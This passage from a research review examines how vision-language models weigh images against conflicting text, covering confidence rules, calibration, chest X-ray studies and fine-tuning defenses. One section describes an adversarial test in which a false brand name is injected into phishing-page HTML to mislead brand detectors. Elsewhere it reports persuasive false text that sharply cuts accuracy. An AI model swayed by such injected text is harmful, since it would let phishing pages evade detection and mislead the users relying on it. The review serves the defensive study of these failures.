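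By the same calculation, LLaVA-NeXT-7B can have 86% in both columns only if it follows the text equally often whether or not it has read the photograph correctly. Either its certainty doesn't separate its correct readings from its mistakes, or the text outweighs the photograph in both cases. The text may outweigh the photograph because the model has a general preference for text, as well as because a plain statement is stronger evidence. The larger LLaVA-NeXT models did somewhat better, following right passages about 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

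Qwen2-VL-7B's ratios are the reverse of what a certainty rule predicts, but only on photographs. On documents, the model followed right passages in 52% of decided conflicts and wrong ones in 37%, and on mathematics the figures were 85% and 70%. On photographs it followed right passages in only 13%, probably largely because of differences in wording. Such differences make up a larger share of the counted conflicts when the passage is right, and a model that keeps its own wording counts as following the image. Right passages corrected half of Qwen2-VL-7B's errors, the same share as for GPT-4o, but its losses to wrong passages were four times GPT-4o's, which differences in wording can't easily explain.

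### A false brand name in a web page

In ordinary use, someone may write a false passage specifically to mislead a model. Deng and colleagues' brand-recognition test is based on phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. One way to catch them is to have a model name the brand on the page and then compare the page's address with that company's real one.

The model gets a screenshot and up to 5,000 characters of text from the page's HTML. In the corrupted version of an imitation Adobe page, the researchers added "The official webpage of MobrisPremier" twice before the original text. A detector that accepts this invented name has no official address for comparison. The prompt calls the screenshot the primary source and warns that the text may contain adversarial attacks. These are some of the accuracies:

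| Model | Screenshot only | With the false name | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Phi3.5 | 84.4% | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.4% | 41.4% | 60.9% |

The false name reduced Molmo-7B-D's accuracy by more than half and had almost no effect on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet. Phi3.5 did far worse with irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia than with the false name, probably because the corrupted HTML still contained the real brand. With the Wikipedia text, Phi3.5 gave its text answer in 79% of decided conflicts, although that answer could only be a guess. The researchers did not report how confident it was in these guesses, so either it followed the less certain source or its confidence was no sign that the answer was right.

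An attacker can also state a false claim as plainly as they like, which raises the model's text-only certainty. A rule of following the surer source would favor such claims. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested open and commercial models with false text that used different persuasive strategies, and average performance fell by more than 48% after a single round. More recent models are still vulnerable to simple false statements. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 questions about photographs, and it scored 96.8% with a correct document and 60.2% with one that contradicted the photograph.

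### Does 90% mean the same for both sources?

Even without an attacker, comparing a model's certainty in an image and a text is fair only if the same level of certainty corresponds to the same accuracy for both. If answers with 90% certainty are right 85% of the time when they come from an image but only 60% of the time when they come from a text, the model should prefer an image answer at 90% to a text answer at 95%.

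Some evidence suggests that whether information comes as text or as an image affects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced the images in 4,500 questions with text descriptions and found that LLaVA became severely overconfident. Giving it a new image generated from the same description partly corrected this. The new image could hardly contain more reliable information than the description, so the improvement seems to come from the format itself. Researchers could correct the model's confidence in each source separately before comparing them, but a correction fitted to accurate descriptions would not protect against false ones.

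A model's high certainty when answering from an image can also depend little on the relevant part of that image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked five open vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether pneumonia is present, without an accompanying text passage. For 452 of the questions, radiologists had marked the region that shows the finding. The researchers blacked out that region and checked which correct answers changed.

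Three of the five models clearly used the X-rays, and all three had been less confident in the answers that changed. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82% in those answers and 94% in the ones that stayed the same. For Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 97.9% and 99.7%.

Part of this difference comes from how the comparison works. A model that is nearly tied between yes and no changes its answer easily, whatever the researchers black out. An answer may also stay the same because there is evidence outside the marked region. The result still shows that high confidence is a poor sign that the model relied on the marked evidence, but it doesn't show that using an X-ray makes a model less sure.

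Confidence was a poor sign of accuracy too. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 81 to 98% across the systems. The probabilities were still somewhat informative. In pairs of X-rays with and without the same finding, the systems that used the images gave "yes" a higher probability for the X-ray with the finding 66 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, misleading preliminary notes changed 78.1% of the decisions that ten models had made correctly from the image alone. Misleading visual additions also changed many decisions. Among all the changed decisions, 74.6% matched the misleading answer when the source was text and 17.6% when it was visual. The benchmark does not relate these changes to the models' certainty, but a doctor's mistaken note is likely to be easy to read, so a model's certainty from the text alone would do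 little to help detect the mistake.

### Keeping the more confident answer

Basavaraj and Chandel tested a rule that uses confidence to choose between two answers. The model answers each question once with the photograph alone (the image answer) and once with the photograph and the retrieved documents (the joint answer). If the answers differ, the rule keeps the one with the higher confidence. The joint answer already draws on both sources, so the rule doesn't quite compare text with image. The researchers compared this rule with a simpler one that always keeps the image answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always keeping the joint answer.

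| Model | False document: more confident answer | False document: image answer | True document, blurred photograph: more confident answer | True document, blurred photograph: image answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | +11 | +19 | −3 | −53 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +20 | +30 | −3 | −47 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +18 | +43 | −3 | −48 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | +22 | +44 | −9 | −51 |

Confidence is useful when heavy blur ruins the photograph. The image answer then usually has lower confidence, so the rule mostly keeps the joint answer, which the true document supports. Always keeping the image answer lowers accuracy by about 50 percentage points. But when the document is false, the confidence rule misses much of the possible gain, because the models are often more confident in the false answer than in the correct one. The rule raises LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy from 32% to 50%, while always keeping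 the image answer raises it to 75%.

Which rule is better depends on how often each situation occurs. If these were the only two situations, the confidence rule would improve LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy when the false documents made up more than about 14% of cases. Always keeping the image answer would improve it more, but only if false documents made up more than about 64% of cases.

The model can also decline to answer when its two answers differ. With false documents, LLaVA-1.6-7B then answered only 39% of the questions and got 81% of those right. With a true document and a blurred photograph, it declined half of the questions and was slightly less accurate on the rest than when it answered every question.

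*Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses only the model's certainty in its image answer to decide how much weight to give text. The model writes a caption for the image, then computes its answer probabilities with and without the caption. The less certain it is from the image alone, the more weight the caption gets. If this method were applied to outside documents, an attacker couldn't overcome a confident image answer by making the text more emphatic. The method would still fail where the image answer is confident and wrong, as in many of the chest X-ray cases.

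The middle-layer correction of Li and colleagues uses confidence at that layer and how much of it remains at the last layer. It raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on their conflict questions from 42.3% to 49.5%. Accuracy was 47.3% without the first signal and 45.1% without the second, so confidence contributed less than how much of it remained.

### Training on right and wrong passages

Deng and colleagues got a larger improvement by fine-tuning models on 1,000 examples. A fifth were text-only, a fifth were ordinary questions about images, and the rest were split equally among questions with right, wrong and irrelevant passages. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs with wrong passages rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, but its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.5% with no passage and from 92.3% to 87.6% with right passages.

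After training, the model followed right passages in 60% of decided conflicts and wrong ones in 20%, a pattern much like GPT-4o's, so it did not simply learn to ignore text. The text-only examples seem to help prevent that, since the researchers report that models trained without them may reject text indiscriminately. The researchers measured accuracy and text preference after training but not certainty, so their results don't show whether training made the model more responsive to its own certainty. Giving all text less weight could also produce the gap between 60% and 20%, if the model is less sure when it misreads the image.

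The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. On documents, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 42.8% with wrong passages but fell from 90.8% to 75.5% with right ones. On mathematics, accuracy with wrong passages rose by less than 4 points. Qwen2-VL-7B did better on documents, gaining 27 points with wrong passages and losing only 2 with right ones.

The training examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong passages, which may have taught the models to distrust text too much for settings where most passages are right. Based on the accuracies above, fine-tuning improves LLaVA-NeXT-7B's results when more than about 10% of the relevant passages are wrong for photographs, or about 32% for documents. If 5% of a company's documents contained errors of this kind, the fine-tuned model would answer about 74% of the document questions correctly, compared with 87% for the original.
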